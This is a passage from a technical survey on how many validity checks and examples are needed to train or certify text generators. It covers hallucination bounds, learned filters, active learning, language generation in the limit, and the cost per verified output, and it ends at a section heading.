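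The noise raises the loss by only about 0.001 on items that the fitted model covers. On items the model misses, the noise makes an infinite loss finite, and at most ln 800, or 6.7, if the uniform density is 1. Missed items are rare because the fitted model is close to p. The proof also requires every model's density to stay between two fixed bounds wherever it isn't zero, and the number of examples rises by a logarithmic factor. This learner is improper because the mixture generally lies outside Q.

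The noise works less well for long texts. The theorem treats the uniform density as a constant, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random 500-word text has probability 50,000^(−500). A missed text would then have a loss of more than 5,400. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) suggests that a high log-loss may matter less than it seems. It proves that when the class contains p, maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even if the log-loss is too large to be informative. Good coverage means that the model severely understates the probability of only a small share of the true data.

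The size of the class remains a problem. Limiting invalid outputs to 1 percent for a network with a billion parameters would require no checks, but it would still take more than a trillion examples.

### Why language models still make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the zero-check result. It shows that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will produce certain errors even if all its training data are valid.

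They relate generating text to a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half the items in this task are random draws from p, which are all valid, and half are invalid texts picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier by calling a text valid when its probability is above 1/(number of invalid texts). Kalai and colleagues prove that

invalidity ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid texts / invalid texts) − calibration gap

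The inequality assumes a finite set of plausible texts and a distribution p that produces only valid ones. It assumes nothing about the model's architecture or class, and a second version covers answers to prompts. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model's outputs exceed the threshold and how often draws from p do.

The proof has two cases, texts above the threshold and texts below it. An invalid text above the threshold adds at least 1/(number of invalid texts) to invalidity but only half that to the misclassification rate, which explains the factor of two. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If the calibration gap is small, the model's outputs fall below the threshold about as often as draws from p do. Valid texts below the threshold have at most (number of valid texts / number of invalid texts) of the model's probability,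 so the rest of its probability below the threshold must be on invalid texts.

Suppose a dataset states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to appear. Each person has one valid date and 364 invalid ones. After 1,600 random examples, about 200 people have not appeared. A calibrated model gives the right dates for the other 800 and spreads its probability for each missing person evenly over 365 dates. As a classifier, it rejects the true statements about the 200 missing people and makes no other mistakes, so its misclassification rate is 10 percent. The calibration gap is zero, so by the inequality at least 19.7 percent of the model's outputs are invalid. The actual figure is 19.9 percent.

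A developer can estimate this error without knowing who is missing. In the same data, about 20 percent of the examples concern a person who appears only once, and this share estimates how much of the true distribution the examples miss. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. The exact bound is lower by a correction for chance, about 12 percentage points with a million examples and 1.5 points with 100 million.

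The zero-check theorem applies to these birthdays too, but it requires far more data. There are 365^1,000 possible lists of birthdays, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5,900. For 1 percent invalidity, the formula gives 590,000 examples, by which point each person has appeared about 590 times. About 4,600 examples would be enough to leave only 1 percent of the people unseen. Rittler and Chaudhuri therefore show that enough examples remove the errors, while Kalai and colleagues consider smaller amounts of data and show how many errors remain when some facts are still missing.

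A model can also avoid errors by giving up calibration. If it states only the 800 birthdays it has seen, its invalidity is zero. All its outputs are then above the threshold, compared with 80 percent of draws from p, and this 20-point calibration gap cancels the bound. Training on log-loss discourages such a gap. If a model puts too much or too little probability on texts above the threshold, slightly rescaling the probabilities of all those texts would lower its loss, so a well-trained model that can make this adjustment has only a small gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, conclude that a model that has later learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

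But giving up calibration may not help a model that produces statements outside its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model assigns to such statements. They assume that true statements are rare and that the training data give no basis for ranking unseen statements by how likely they are to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that produces unseen statements hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone can't eliminate the problem.

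Many kinds of validity follow rules that also apply to unseen outputs. A new LaTeX formula, for example, must have matching braces, so anyone who knows this rule can tell a good one from a broken one.

### When validity follows a simple rule

Rittler and Chaudhuri's other main result makes use of such structure. It assumes that the validity function v belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension D, and it no longer requires Q to contain p. For example, a rule might give an item a weighted total of 13 measured features and accept it if the total is above some threshold. Rules of this form have VC dimension 14. The learner takes five steps:

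1. Fit the model with the lowest loss on the examples, ignoring validity.
2. Draw outputs from the fitted model and check each one.
3. Draw fresh examples and label them valid without checking them.
4. Choose a rule from the class that agrees with all these labels.
5. Draw outputs from the fitted model and release only those that the rule accepts.

The chosen rule must be accurate on both the true data and the fitted model's outputs. Mistakes on the true data raise the loss because the filter removes valid items that the generator should cover. Each such item adds at most M to the loss, so the algorithm keeps the filter from rejecting more than ε1/(2M) of the true data, or 5 percent when M/ε1 = 10. The filter doesn't raise the loss in any other way, since removing rejected outputs can only increase the probability of those that remain.

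The filter can mistakenly accept invalid outputs, and the last step, renormalising, increases their share of what is released. Suppose half of the fitted model's outputs are valid, and the filter accepts all of these plus invalid ones amounting to 0.5 percent of all outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it releases 505, of which five, or about 1 percent, are invalid. If only 2 percent of the outputs were valid, the same filter would release 25, of which five, or 20 percent, would be invalid. To compensate, the algorithm limits the filter's error rate on the model's outputs to γε2/2, where γ is a lower bound on the models' validity. When ε2 is 1 percent, this limit is 0.25 percent for γ = 0.5 and 0.01 percent for γ = 0.02.

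Up to constants, the number of checks is

(D × log(1/(γε2)) + log(1/δ)) / (γε2)

With D = 14, γ = 0.5, ε2 = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,400 checks. At ten minutes each, they would take about 2,600 hours, compared with 23,000 for the 2018 algorithm. The table compares the two methods under different conditions. It leaves out constants, so the ratios are rough.

| Setting | Checks, general algorithm | Checks, learned filter |
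|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 138,000 | 15,400 |
| ε1 halved | 553,000 | 15,400 |
| ε2 cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1,380,000 | 219,000 |
| γ = 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 138,000 | 219,000 |
| D = 140 instead of 14 | 138,000 | 149,000 |

A stricter loss requirement increases the number of examples needed but not the number of checks, because the learner uses checks only to find the validity rule. The filter loses its advantage when the rule is complicated or most outputs are invalid. In the starting case, the methods need the same number of checks when about 7.5 percent of outputs are valid. In the birthday example, D is 1,000 because each person's date is a separate fact, and the formula gives about 600,000 checks even if 80 percent of outputs are valid.

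The filter also simplifies the computation, because step 1 is an ordinary fit, whereas the general algorithm has to search for a model that excludes every known failure. Finding a rule that agrees with all the labels can still be hard for some classes. If half of the draws are valid, each released output takes about two draws, but this matters little if checking an output costs a hundred times as much as generating one.

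The theorem requires a lower bound γ on the validity of every model in Q, but only models with a low loss matter, because step 1 is unlikely to choose any others. A developer could check 100 outputs of the fitted model first. If 70 are valid, the model's true validity is almost certainly above 50 percent.

If validity is close to zero, Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest mixing in another generator whose outputs are known to be valid reasonably often. With the capped log-loss, giving this generator a weight of ε1/8 raises the loss by at most ε1/4 and guarantees that some outputs are valid. The number of checks then depends on ε1 × ε2 instead of γ × ε2. With ε1 = 0.1, about 100,000 checks are needed, which is not much better than the general algorithm.

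### Checking only the informative outputs

The learner could infer the results of many of the 15,400 checks from earlier answers. Suppose a text is valid if it has at most t characters, and the learner knows that a text of 1,000 characters is valid and one of 1,200 is not. An output of 500 characters must then be valid, so the learner doesn't need to check it. An active learner checks an output only if the rules consistent with every earlier answer give different results for it.

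To learn this length rule with an error rate of 0.25 percent and 95 percent confidence, a learner that checks random outputs needs about 1,200 checks. An active learner can draw the same 1,200 outputs, sort them by length and check the middle one. The result shows whether half of the outputs are valid, and repeating this on the other half finds the boundary after at most 11 checks.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how well this approach works for other rules. It is based on the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of outputs. The share of outputs on which at least one of these rules differs from the true rule is divided by r, and θ is the largest value of this ratio for any r above the target error. For the length rule, a cutoff that is slightly too low misclassifies up to a share r of outputs, and one that is slightly too high misclassifies up to another share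 r, so the total is 2r and θ is 2.

Now suppose outputs are spread evenly over 200 topics and the rule forbids exactly one of them. Any wrong rule differs from the true one on two topics, or 1 percent of outputs. Together, though, the wrong rules differ from the true one on every topic, so θ is 100. Checking an output on one topic then gives the learner little information about the others, so it has to check the topics one by one, much as in the needle example.

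Active learners need about D × θ × log(1/ε) checks, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where ε is the rule's permitted error rate. With D = 14 and ε = γε2 = 0.005, this gives about 150 checks for θ = 2 and 740 for θ = 10. The saving disappears when θ reaches its maximum of 1/ε, which is 200 here. Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest that an active version of their algorithm could achieve such savings under favourable conditions, but don't prove a bound for it. Certifying the finished generator would still take 299 checks, about twice as many as learning the rule when θ = 2.

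The saving also depends on which items the learner may ask about. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* considers guarantees that must hold for every distribution of items. If the learner can only choose from items it has drawn, the number of checks for weighted-total rules with several features can grow almost in proportion to 1/ε. If it can write its own items, the number grows only with log(1/ε) for such rules with two features. A developer could therefore save checks by editing outputs to lie near the suspected boundary, as long as the checker can still judge them.

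*Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) applies a related idea to designing molecules. Its method estimates validity from actively chosen queries and trains a generator to favour points with high estimates. The paper proves a lower bound on the generator's validity that increases with the size of the region the method is guaranteed to have found valid. The bound can be weak if this region is small compared with the space over which the generator spreads its probability.

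### Noticing when an assumption fails

A developer can test for some failures without any checks. If the fitted model is within ε1 of p in total variation distance, the fractions of its outputs and of fresh examples that exceed any probability threshold can differ by at most ε1, apart from sampling error. Suppose 95 percent of 1,000 outputs exceed a threshold but only 80 percent of 1,000 fresh examples do. The difference is 15 points, give or take three, so the distance can't be below 0.1. However, a model may pass this test and still be bad, as the calibrated birthday model shows.

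With 17,000 examples, a million models and p in the class Q, invalidity should be at most about 0.1 percent. If a developer checks 100 outputs and finds three invalid, at least one assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of finding three or more at that rate is less than one in 5,000. Q may not contain p, the training may not have found the best fit, or some of the examples may have been invalid or not independent.

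Adding data can help to distinguish these causes. For the birthdays, invalid outputs become less common as the examples include more people, but more data does not help when the model class is too limited. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second case with a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The only possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts from only the previous two words, which are "out of" in both cases, so if the prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time no matter how much text it is trained on.

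An error rate that rises steeply with the length of the text is another warning sign. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when p lies outside the class, the fitted model's squared Hellinger distance from p can exceed the best available model's by a factor proportional to text length. If the best model in the class is at 0.0001 and texts are 1,000 words long, the fitted one may be at around 0.1, leaving out constants. In the worst case, the fit learns nothing useful. They prove that every method that adds up losses word by word can suffer from this growth in error. Another statistical method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. Rittler and Chaudhuri leave open how many checks a log-loss learner needs when p lies outside Q.

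If no rule in the class agrees with all the labels, for example because two outputs with identical features got different verdicts, then either the assumption of a simple validity rule is wrong or the checker made a mistake. If a rule does agree with all the labels, the assumption could still be wrong, since a flexible class may fit a small number of checks by chance. The developer should therefore test the filter on items that were not used to choose the rule. Fresh examples need no checks because they are all valid, and the share of them that the filter rejects estimates how often it wrongly rejects. In the starting case, that share should be at most 5 percent. To find out how often the filter wrongly accepts, the developer has to check a sample of the released outputs. The 299-check test does this without relying on either assumption.

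### If the examples need checking too

Both theorems assume that the examples are valid. If only 80 percent of the raw data are valid, the method that needed no checks under this assumption needs about 4,200 checks to collect 3,400 valid examples.

The learned filter needs about 2,000 clean examples in the starting case, which adds about 2,500 checks to the 15,400. But the number of examples grows with 1/ε1². If the loss requirement were ten times stricter, the learner would need about 170,000 examples and more than 210,000 checks to clean them, so cleaning would take far more checks than learning the rule. The general algorithm needs a similar number of clean examples, so it would require the same extra checks.

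Leaving the errors in to save money is risky. If 2 percent of the examples are invalid, a model fit by maximum likelihood, with enough data and a suitable model class, will approach 2 percent invalid outputs, and more examples of the same kind won't lower that to 1 percent. The filter is also affected, because step 3 labels the remaining errors as valid, which may lead the learner to a rule that accepts more of them.

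## Guaranteeing no invalid outputs from examples and a few questions

The methods so far all let through a small share of invalid outputs. Ruling them out entirely requires deduction. If the true validity rule belongs to a known class, a learner can use examples and checks to eliminate other rules in that class, and any item that all the remaining rules accept must be valid.

In Valiant's 1984 model, the learner receives random valid examples and may check whether any item is valid. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule that accepts no invalid items and rejects at most a share ε of the true data. A developer could use such a rule as a filter that never releases anything invalid.

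In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues worked out which classes of rules a learner can learn in this model. They describe each item by d yes/no features, so there are 2^d items. A class is learnable if the numbers of examples and checks the learner needs grow at most polynomially with d, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without this limit, every class would be learnable, since the learner could check all 2^d items. Hanneke and colleagues drop Valiant's additional requirements that the learner run in polynomial time and return a rule from the class.

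### What a learner can safely accept

Suppose again that a text is valid if it has at most t characters, and that the longest of 1,000 examples has 950. Every rule that fits the examples accepts all texts of up to 950 characters, so the learner can accept them too without checking any of them. It has to reject longer texts, but these are probably rare in the true data, because none of the 1,000 examples was longer.

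The items that all remaining rules accept form the safe set, which theorists call the closure. For some classes of rules, it stays too small to be useful. Suppose items have two numerical features, and the valid ones lie on one side of an unknown straight line. The safe set is then the convex hull of the examples, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. If the true data lie on a circle, the hull meets the circle only at the examples, so the learner will reject practically all future data no matter how many examples it collects.

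Natarajan and Shvaytser showed around 1990 that a class is learnable from valid examples alone exactly when the VC dimension of its possible safe sets grows at most polynomially with d.

### Replacing the examples with a few questions

Checks can enlarge the safe set by eliminating more rules. Hanneke and colleagues show that a class is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when a learner can always do the following with a modest number of checks:

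1. Take any set of examples, however large, that some rule in the class accepts.
2. Make a plan of checks, in which each check may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
3. Carry out the plan and forget the examples, keeping only the answers.
4. Find that every rule consistent with those answers accepts all the examples.

They call such a plan an adaptive-query compression scheme. Its size, the largest number of checks it can require, must be at most polynomial in d. For the length rule, one check is enough. Once the learner knows the 950-character text is valid, it learns nothing more from the other 999 examples. The learner could have predicted the result of this check, since the text was itself an example. Whenever a class can be learned from examples alone, there is a plan of this kind that checks only examples.

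Other classes require checks on new items. In one construction by Hanneke and colleagues, each item has a number and one of two types, and one number is secret. An item of the first type is valid unless its number is the secret one, and an item of the second type is valid if its number is at least as large as the secret one. With a million numbers, checking the second-type item numbered 500,000 shows which half contains the secret number, and repeating this on the remaining numbers finds it in 20 checks. In the needle example, no check could halve the possibilities this way. The order of the checks matters here too, because a learner that had to list its checks in advance would need to include every one the search might call for, about a million.

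To see why a plan is enough for learning, suppose the learner draws n examples, carries out the plan and accepts exactly the items that all remaining rules accept. It accepts nothing invalid, because the true rule is among the remaining ones. The plan also ensures that it accepts all n examples. Whether it will accept most future data depends on how many different safe sets it could have ended up with. The safe set depends only on the record of checks and answers, and with N items and at most k checks there are at most (2N)^(k+1) possible records. If we split the risk δ evenly over all these records, the zero-failure formula shows that it is enough to draw

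n = ((k + 1) × ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million items, a plan of 20 checks, ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, that is about 31,000 examples. The number of rules in the class makes no difference.

The proof in the other direction turns a learner into a plan. It runs the learner on the given examples as if they were all the true data, and requires only rough accuracy. The learner's checks, plus a check on each example it drew, settle a fixed fraction of the examples. The proof sets those aside and repeats this on the rest. If each round settles a third of what remains, 1,000 examples take 18 rounds. The difficulty is that a learner might accept an item that the answers to its checks don't prove valid, and happen to be right. Hanneke and colleagues show that if a class is learnable at all, some learner succeeds by accepting only items it can prove valid.

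### One bad item among a million

This learner can fail even on a very simple class of rules. Suppose the possible rules are "everything is valid" and, for each item, "everything but this item is valid". No rule rejects two items, so the VC dimension is 1. The problem would be trivial if the developer tolerated a small share of invalid outputs, because a generator that picks uniformly at random from a million items would produce the invalid one only once in a million outputs on average.

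Now suppose the learner must rule the bad item out. The true data are spread evenly over the valid items, the learner may reject 1 percent of them, and it has seen 10,000 different examples. The bad item could be any of the other 990,000. Each check that comes back valid eliminates one candidate. The learner can also leave about 10,000 items unchecked and reject them all, which works if the bad one is among them. Its chance of success is therefore at most

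(number of checks + 10,001) / 990,000

and reaching 95 percent takes about 930,000 checks, or 155,000 hours at ten minutes each. Certifying that at most 1 percent of outputs are invalid took 299.

If examples are easy to get, the learner can instead skip the checks and accept only items it has seen. After about 4.6 million random examples, it will have seen about 99 percent of the valid items. But the number of items doubles with each additional yes/no feature, and so does the number of checks or examples either approach needs. With infinitely many items, no fixed number of examples and checks is enough.

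The example shows that a low VC dimension doesn't make a class learnable in Valiant's model, although it does in PAC learning. Learnability here depends more on how many items the rules can reject one at a time, a quantity related to the class's star number. A low VC dimension is still necessary, because if the dimension is D, the learner needs at least (D − 1)/9 examples or at least that many checks.

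Valiant's model therefore lies strictly between PAC learning and learning from valid examples alone. Hanneke and colleagues note that this is unusual, because in most models checks only reduce the resources or time needed for learning, whereas here they also change which classes are learnable.

### Three checks for a straight line

The straight-line rule is one of the classes that become learnable with checks. The convex hull of the examples fails because it can have as many corners as there are examples, so it fits them too closely. Hanneke and colleagues replace it with a triangle that contains the hull and lies entirely on the valid side of the line.

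Suppose the examples fill a square with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and an item (x, y) is valid if 2x + y is at least −0.5. The learner doesn't know this rule. It picks a corner, say (1,1), extends the two sides that meet there, and closes the shape with a third line through (0,0). This gives a triangle with corners (1,1), (1,−1) and (−1,1). The last of these is invalid, so the learner tries another corner of the square. From (0,0) it gets a triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), and all three are valid. Since the valid items all lie on one side of a line, everything inside the triangle must be valid too.

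One of the corners always works. If we slide the true boundary towards the square without turning it, it first touches the square at some corner, and the two sides meeting there open away from the boundary. The learner can therefore try each corner in turn, using three checks per corner. It always returns a triangle, which is completely described by its three corners, so a triangle that holds many examples will very probably hold most future data.

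With d numerical features, the rule compares a weighted total of the features with a threshold, and the triangle becomes a shape with up to d + 1 corners. There are far too many candidate shapes to test separately, but a method for locating many points relative to an unknown boundary reduces the work. Up to constant factors, the totals are

examples: (d² × log d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

checks: d³ × log³ d × log(1/(εδ))

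With 13 features, ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, this is about 1.2 million checks. The learned filter needed about 15,400 for a rule of the same kind, but it let 1 percent invalid outputs through. Tightening ε to 0.1 percent raises the number of checks only to about 1.6 million, because it depends logarithmically on ε. The number actually required could be far lower, since the best known lower bound grows only in proportion to d. The algorithm also doesn't run in polynomial time.

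The result requires checking items with in-between values. If all the features are yes/no, the same weighted-total rules are not learnable. For example, if there are 20 features, each with a weight of −1, and the total must be at least −19, the only invalid item is the one with all 20 features. Other weights single out any other item in the same way, so the learner again faces one bad item among about a million. A chemist can check in-between values by testing a mixture with half a gram of an ingredient, but a code reviewer can't do the same for a feature such as whether a program contains a function.

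### When no known rule fits

All these gains assume that validity follows a rule in a class the learner knows. Agnostic learning drops this assumption. The learner sees random items labelled valid or invalid, the labels can follow any pattern, and the learner must make at most slightly more mistakes than the best rule in the class. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if an efficient agnostic learner uses membership queries and works for every distribution of items, another efficient learner can do the same using only random labelled examples.

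Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, contrast this with the case where some rule in the class fits perfectly. In that case, queries let efficient algorithms learn more, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) lists several classes that researchers know how to learn only with queries, including the languages that simple machines called finite automata recognise.

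The assumption that a known rule fits matters because it connects items to each other. If the length rule holds, a verdict on one strange 5,000-character text also settles whether all shorter texts, or all longer ones, are valid. Without this assumption, verdicts on items outside the data may be random and give no information about the items that matter.

In the simplest version of a related proof, Lange and Qiao fix each item's verdict with a real coin flip, answer the learner's queries with these verdicts, and pass on only the labelled examples that happen to agree with them, so everything the learner sees is consistent. The remaining examples may have an odd distribution, but a learner that has to work for every distribution must still do well on them. Lange and Qiao apply this to testable learning, where the learner may give up if the data lack an assumed property. They show that a testable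 learner with queries can't be much faster than an ordinary learner that relies on the same property and uses only examples.

Knowing the distribution can also make queries useful, even if no rule fits perfectly. Suppose all combinations of n yes/no features are equally common, and only k of the features affect validity. A learner with queries can change one feature of an item, see whether the verdict flips, and find the rule in time that grows like 2^k times a polynomial in n. Researchers believe that learning from random examples with noisy labels takes time that grows like n^k. If n = 1,000 and k = 10, then 2^k is about 1,000 and n^k is 10^30, though this comparison ignores constants in the exponents.

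Checks may still be useful to someone training a generator, despite Feldman's theorem. His learner's labelled examples already include invalid items, whereas a generator's training data contain only valid ones.

### Producing valid strings in the limit

Valiant's learner has to accept nearly all the true data. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a model called language generation in the limit, which doesn't have this requirement. A language here is any infinite set of valid strings, and the learner knows a collection of languages that includes the true one. Valid strings arrive one by one, in any order, and every valid string eventually appears. After each arrival the learner outputs a string that hasn't appeared yet. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

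Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed without any checks for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the strings are whole numbers and all but one are valid. If the learner always outputs a number larger than any it has seen or produced, it will eventually pass the invalid one and make no mistakes after that. Valiant's learner had to check nearly everything in a class like this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner avoids those checks, but it may produce only a small part of the language, and it never finds out when it has passed the invalid number.

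Some uncountable collections are too hard for this. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe one in which each language contains either all whole numbers from some point upwards or all negative whole numbers. Its other members can be anything. A learner that knew which type it faced could simply count upwards or downwards. To defeat a learner that doesn't know, an adversary proceeds as follows:

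1. List 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner outputs a larger number that hasn't appeared. It must do so eventually, because the true language might consist of exactly these numbers.
2. Leave that number out for good, and list −1 instead.
3. Continue with still larger numbers until the learner again outputs one that hasn't appeared. Leave it out too, list −2, and carry on in this way.

The finished list contains every negative number, so it is a language in the collection, but the learner has made infinitely many mistakes.

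A learner with unlimited checks can handle this collection. It checks −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping any that have already appeared, and outputs each one that is valid. If one is invalid, the language must be of the upward type, so the learner switches to ever larger positive numbers. If none is invalid, all its outputs are valid, but it can never stop checking, because the next negative number might be missing from the language. Bai and colleagues give a general algorithm like this for any countable union of collections, provided each is easy enough on its own.

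By contrast, they prove that any fixed number of checks adds nothing to what a learner can generate. In their proof, a learner without checks simulates the checking learner from the beginning each time a new string arrives, using all the strings so far. It answers each of the simulated learner's questions "valid" if the string has already appeared and "invalid" otherwise, then outputs whatever the checking learner would output.

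Some of the "invalid" answers will be wrong at first, but every valid string eventually appears and corrects them. A corrected answer may lead the simulated learner to ask different questions later, and some of those may get wrong answers too. With three questions, the possible sequences of answers form a tree with 15 nodes, and each change moves the simulation forward through the tree, so the answers settle after at most 14 changes. The settled answers must be correct, and from then on both learners produce the same outputs. With unlimited questions, the tree is infinite, so the answers may never settle.

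The argument relies on a complete and error-free list. Bai and colleagues also consider a version of their collection in which languages of the upward type always contain 0 and the others never do. The learner can count downwards until it sees a 0, then switch to counting upwards. But if the list may include a single false string, the learner can no longer conclude from a 0 that the language is of the upward type, and they show that generation becomes impossible. Checking whether 0 is in the language would make generation possible again, so even a few checks can make a large difference when the examples contain errors.

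### How many examples a few checks can save

Even with perfect data, a string can take a very long time to appear. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, ask how many different examples a learner needs before all its outputs are certain to be valid, whatever the true language and the order of the examples. They consider finite collections of languages and assume every check is truthful.

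Suppose the collection has two languages that share exactly 100 strings. If those 100 arrive first, the learner can't tell which language is the true one and has no unseen string that is valid in both. The next example belongs to only one of the languages and so identifies the true one, which means the learner needs 101 examples. In general, the number of examples has to exceed the largest finite number of strings that any group of languages in the collection shares. If a group shares infinitely many strings, the learner can always output a shared string that hasn't appeared.

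Checks reduce the number of examples the learner needs by eliminating languages. The learner picks two languages that are still possible and checks a string that belongs to only one of them. Either answer eliminates at least one language. After f checks, the collection is at least f languages smaller, and the learner needs only as many examples as the smaller collection requires.

Butoi and Cotterell work this out for partially ordered languages. A machine with a limited number of states recognises each of these languages by reading a string one symbol at a time. It can stay in a state but can't return to one it has left. Suppose there are five languages with a two-symbol alphabet, and each machine has four states. Running all five machines side by side finds the shared strings. If every machine stayed in the same state on some symbol of a shared string, repeating that symbol would give infinitely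 many shared strings. So if the number of shared strings is finite, each symbol must move at least one machine forward. Each machine can move forward at most three times, so a shared string has at most 15 symbols. There are 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, and 65,536 examples are always enough. For an alphabet of size a, n languages and s states per machine, the bound is a^(n(s − 1) + 1).

| Checks | Languages left | Longest shared string | Examples that are enough |
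|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 65,536 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 128 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 0 |

Each of the first three checks divides the bound by eight, so later checks save less. If an example costs one cent and a check costs $200, the first check saves up to $573 worth of examples, the second $72 and the third $9, so only the first would be worth its price. Butoi and Cotterell suggest that their assumptions fit tasks where outputs must follow one of a few known formats and an automatic validator can test them. For those tasks, all four checks would cost almost nothing.

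These bounds may overstate how many examples the checks save, because a particular collection may need far fewer examples even without checks. The bound is fairly tight for two languages. Butoi and Cotterell construct two languages that have four-state machines and share 69 strings, so a learner without checks needs at least 70 examples, compared with the bound of 128.

For other kinds of language, the effect of checks varies widely. If the machines can return to earlier states, three checks reduce the bound for the same five languages from 2^1,024 examples to 65,536. For context-free languages, which can describe nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages, no algorithm can compute how many examples are enough, with or without checks.

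A learner cannot always eliminate half of the languages with each check, because a suitable string may not exist. With an alphabet of ten symbols, one of Butoi and Cotterell's constructions gives ten languages. Language 1 contains the strings in which the first symbol appears any number of times and every other symbol appears exactly once. Language 2 is defined the same way for the second symbol, and so on. Any two of these languages share only the 3,628,800 strings that use every symbol exactly once. Every string belongs to all ten languages, to just one or to none, so in the worst case each check eliminates a single language. The learner then still needs more than 3.6 million examples after eight checks, when two languages remain, but needs none once a ninth check leaves only one.

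A learner that needs many examples may still make few mistakes. Butoi and Cotterell cite a 2026 result by Kleinberg and colleagues that for any finite collection of n languages, some learner makes at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ mistakes. With five languages, that is at most two mistakes, though the learner may need tens of thousands of examples before it can rule out further mistakes.

### Knowing when the outputs have become valid

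A developer who wants to release a generator needs to know when it has stopped making mistakes. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can determine this. The learner outputs an infinite set of strings in each round. It may issue a certificate only if every language that fits all the evidence contains the whole set, and it must eventually issue one whatever the true language is. Unlike a pass in the zero-failure test, this certificate guarantees, with no risk of error, that the set contains no invalid outputs, provided the true language is in the collection.

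Mansouri and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee no invalid outputs without checks under one condition. Each language must contain a finite set of strings such that all the languages containing that set have infinitely many strings in common. Once the strings in that set have appeared, the learner can output strings that all the remaining languages share.

Finite collections of languages always meet the condition, and one well-chosen string is enough. With five languages, strings fall into at most 32 groups according to which languages contain them. The true language is infinite, so at least one of its groups is infinite. Every language that contains one string from that group contains the whole group, so a single example from it makes infinitely many outputs safe. The 65,536 examples in the earlier calculation therefore allow for the worst order, in which the uninformative strings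 come first.

Some infinite collections also allow quick certificates. Suppose each language consists of all texts that fit a pattern such as XYX, where X and Y stand for any pieces of text, including empty ones. A learner that has seen "abba" but doesn't know the pattern can safely output "aabbbbaa" and "aaabbbbbbaaa", which double and triple each letter of "abba". Whatever pieces produced "abba", doubling or tripling the letters inside them produces the longer texts. The learner needs only one nonempty example to issue a certificate, so it needs at most two different examples, since only one of them can be empty.

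If exactly one whole number is invalid, examples alone never justify a certificate, because any number that hasn't appeared could be the invalid one. With checks, the learner can test 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds the invalid number. If 5,000 turns out to be invalid, every other number is valid and the learner can issue its certificate.

This stops working if the collection also includes the possibility that every number is valid. Suppose every number is in fact valid. After a million checks, the next number could still be the invalid one as far as the learner can tell, so it can prove safe only the numbers it has seen or checked. Choosing different checks doesn't help, because any finite number of them leaves infinitely many candidates for the invalid number. A learner could assume that everything is valid until a check shows otherwise, and it would be right from the first round, but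 it could never issue a certificate.

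## Finding one valid output: when to generate more and when to check

Many users need only one valid output, such as a correct proof of a particular theorem, rather than a guarantee about everything a generator might produce. They can't change the generator, but they can draw more outputs, look at a proxy score for each one, and decide which to check. They stop when an output passes, and they aim to reach that point at the lowest expected cost. The calculations assume that checks are always right, since verifiers that accept wrong outputs need separate treatment.

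### What one verified output costs

The simplest policy is to check every output as it arrives. If a share p of outputs is valid, this takes 1/p outputs on average and the same number of checks:

expected cost = (price of an output + price of a check) / p

With First Proof's figures for GPT-6 Astra ($3.60 per output, about $960 per check and seven proofs in ten correct), a verified proof costs about $1,377. Without the price of the check, the formula gives $5.14. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares language models this second way, dividing the price of an attempt by its chance of success. This measure works for benchmarks with an answer key, where checking costs almost nothing, but it understates the cost of a verified research proof by a factor of about 270.

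The formula applies to one problem at a time, and an average pass rate over many problems can mislead. Suppose a generator solves half of a user's problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The average pass rate is 50 percent, which suggests two attempts per problem. But the easy problems take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones take ten, so the overall average is about 5.6. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

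On a problem like those 44, a user who keeps checking until something passes may never stop. Erol and colleagues therefore include hiring a human expert as an option, which caps the cost. The user seldom knows p in advance, but can give up once the search has cost as much as the expert would, and then hire the expert. The total is at most twice what the better choice would have cost. In GDPval, a draft and its review cost about $87 and an expert's own work cost $361, so a firm following this rule would give up after four failed drafts and spend at most $708.

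### Checking every output or training once

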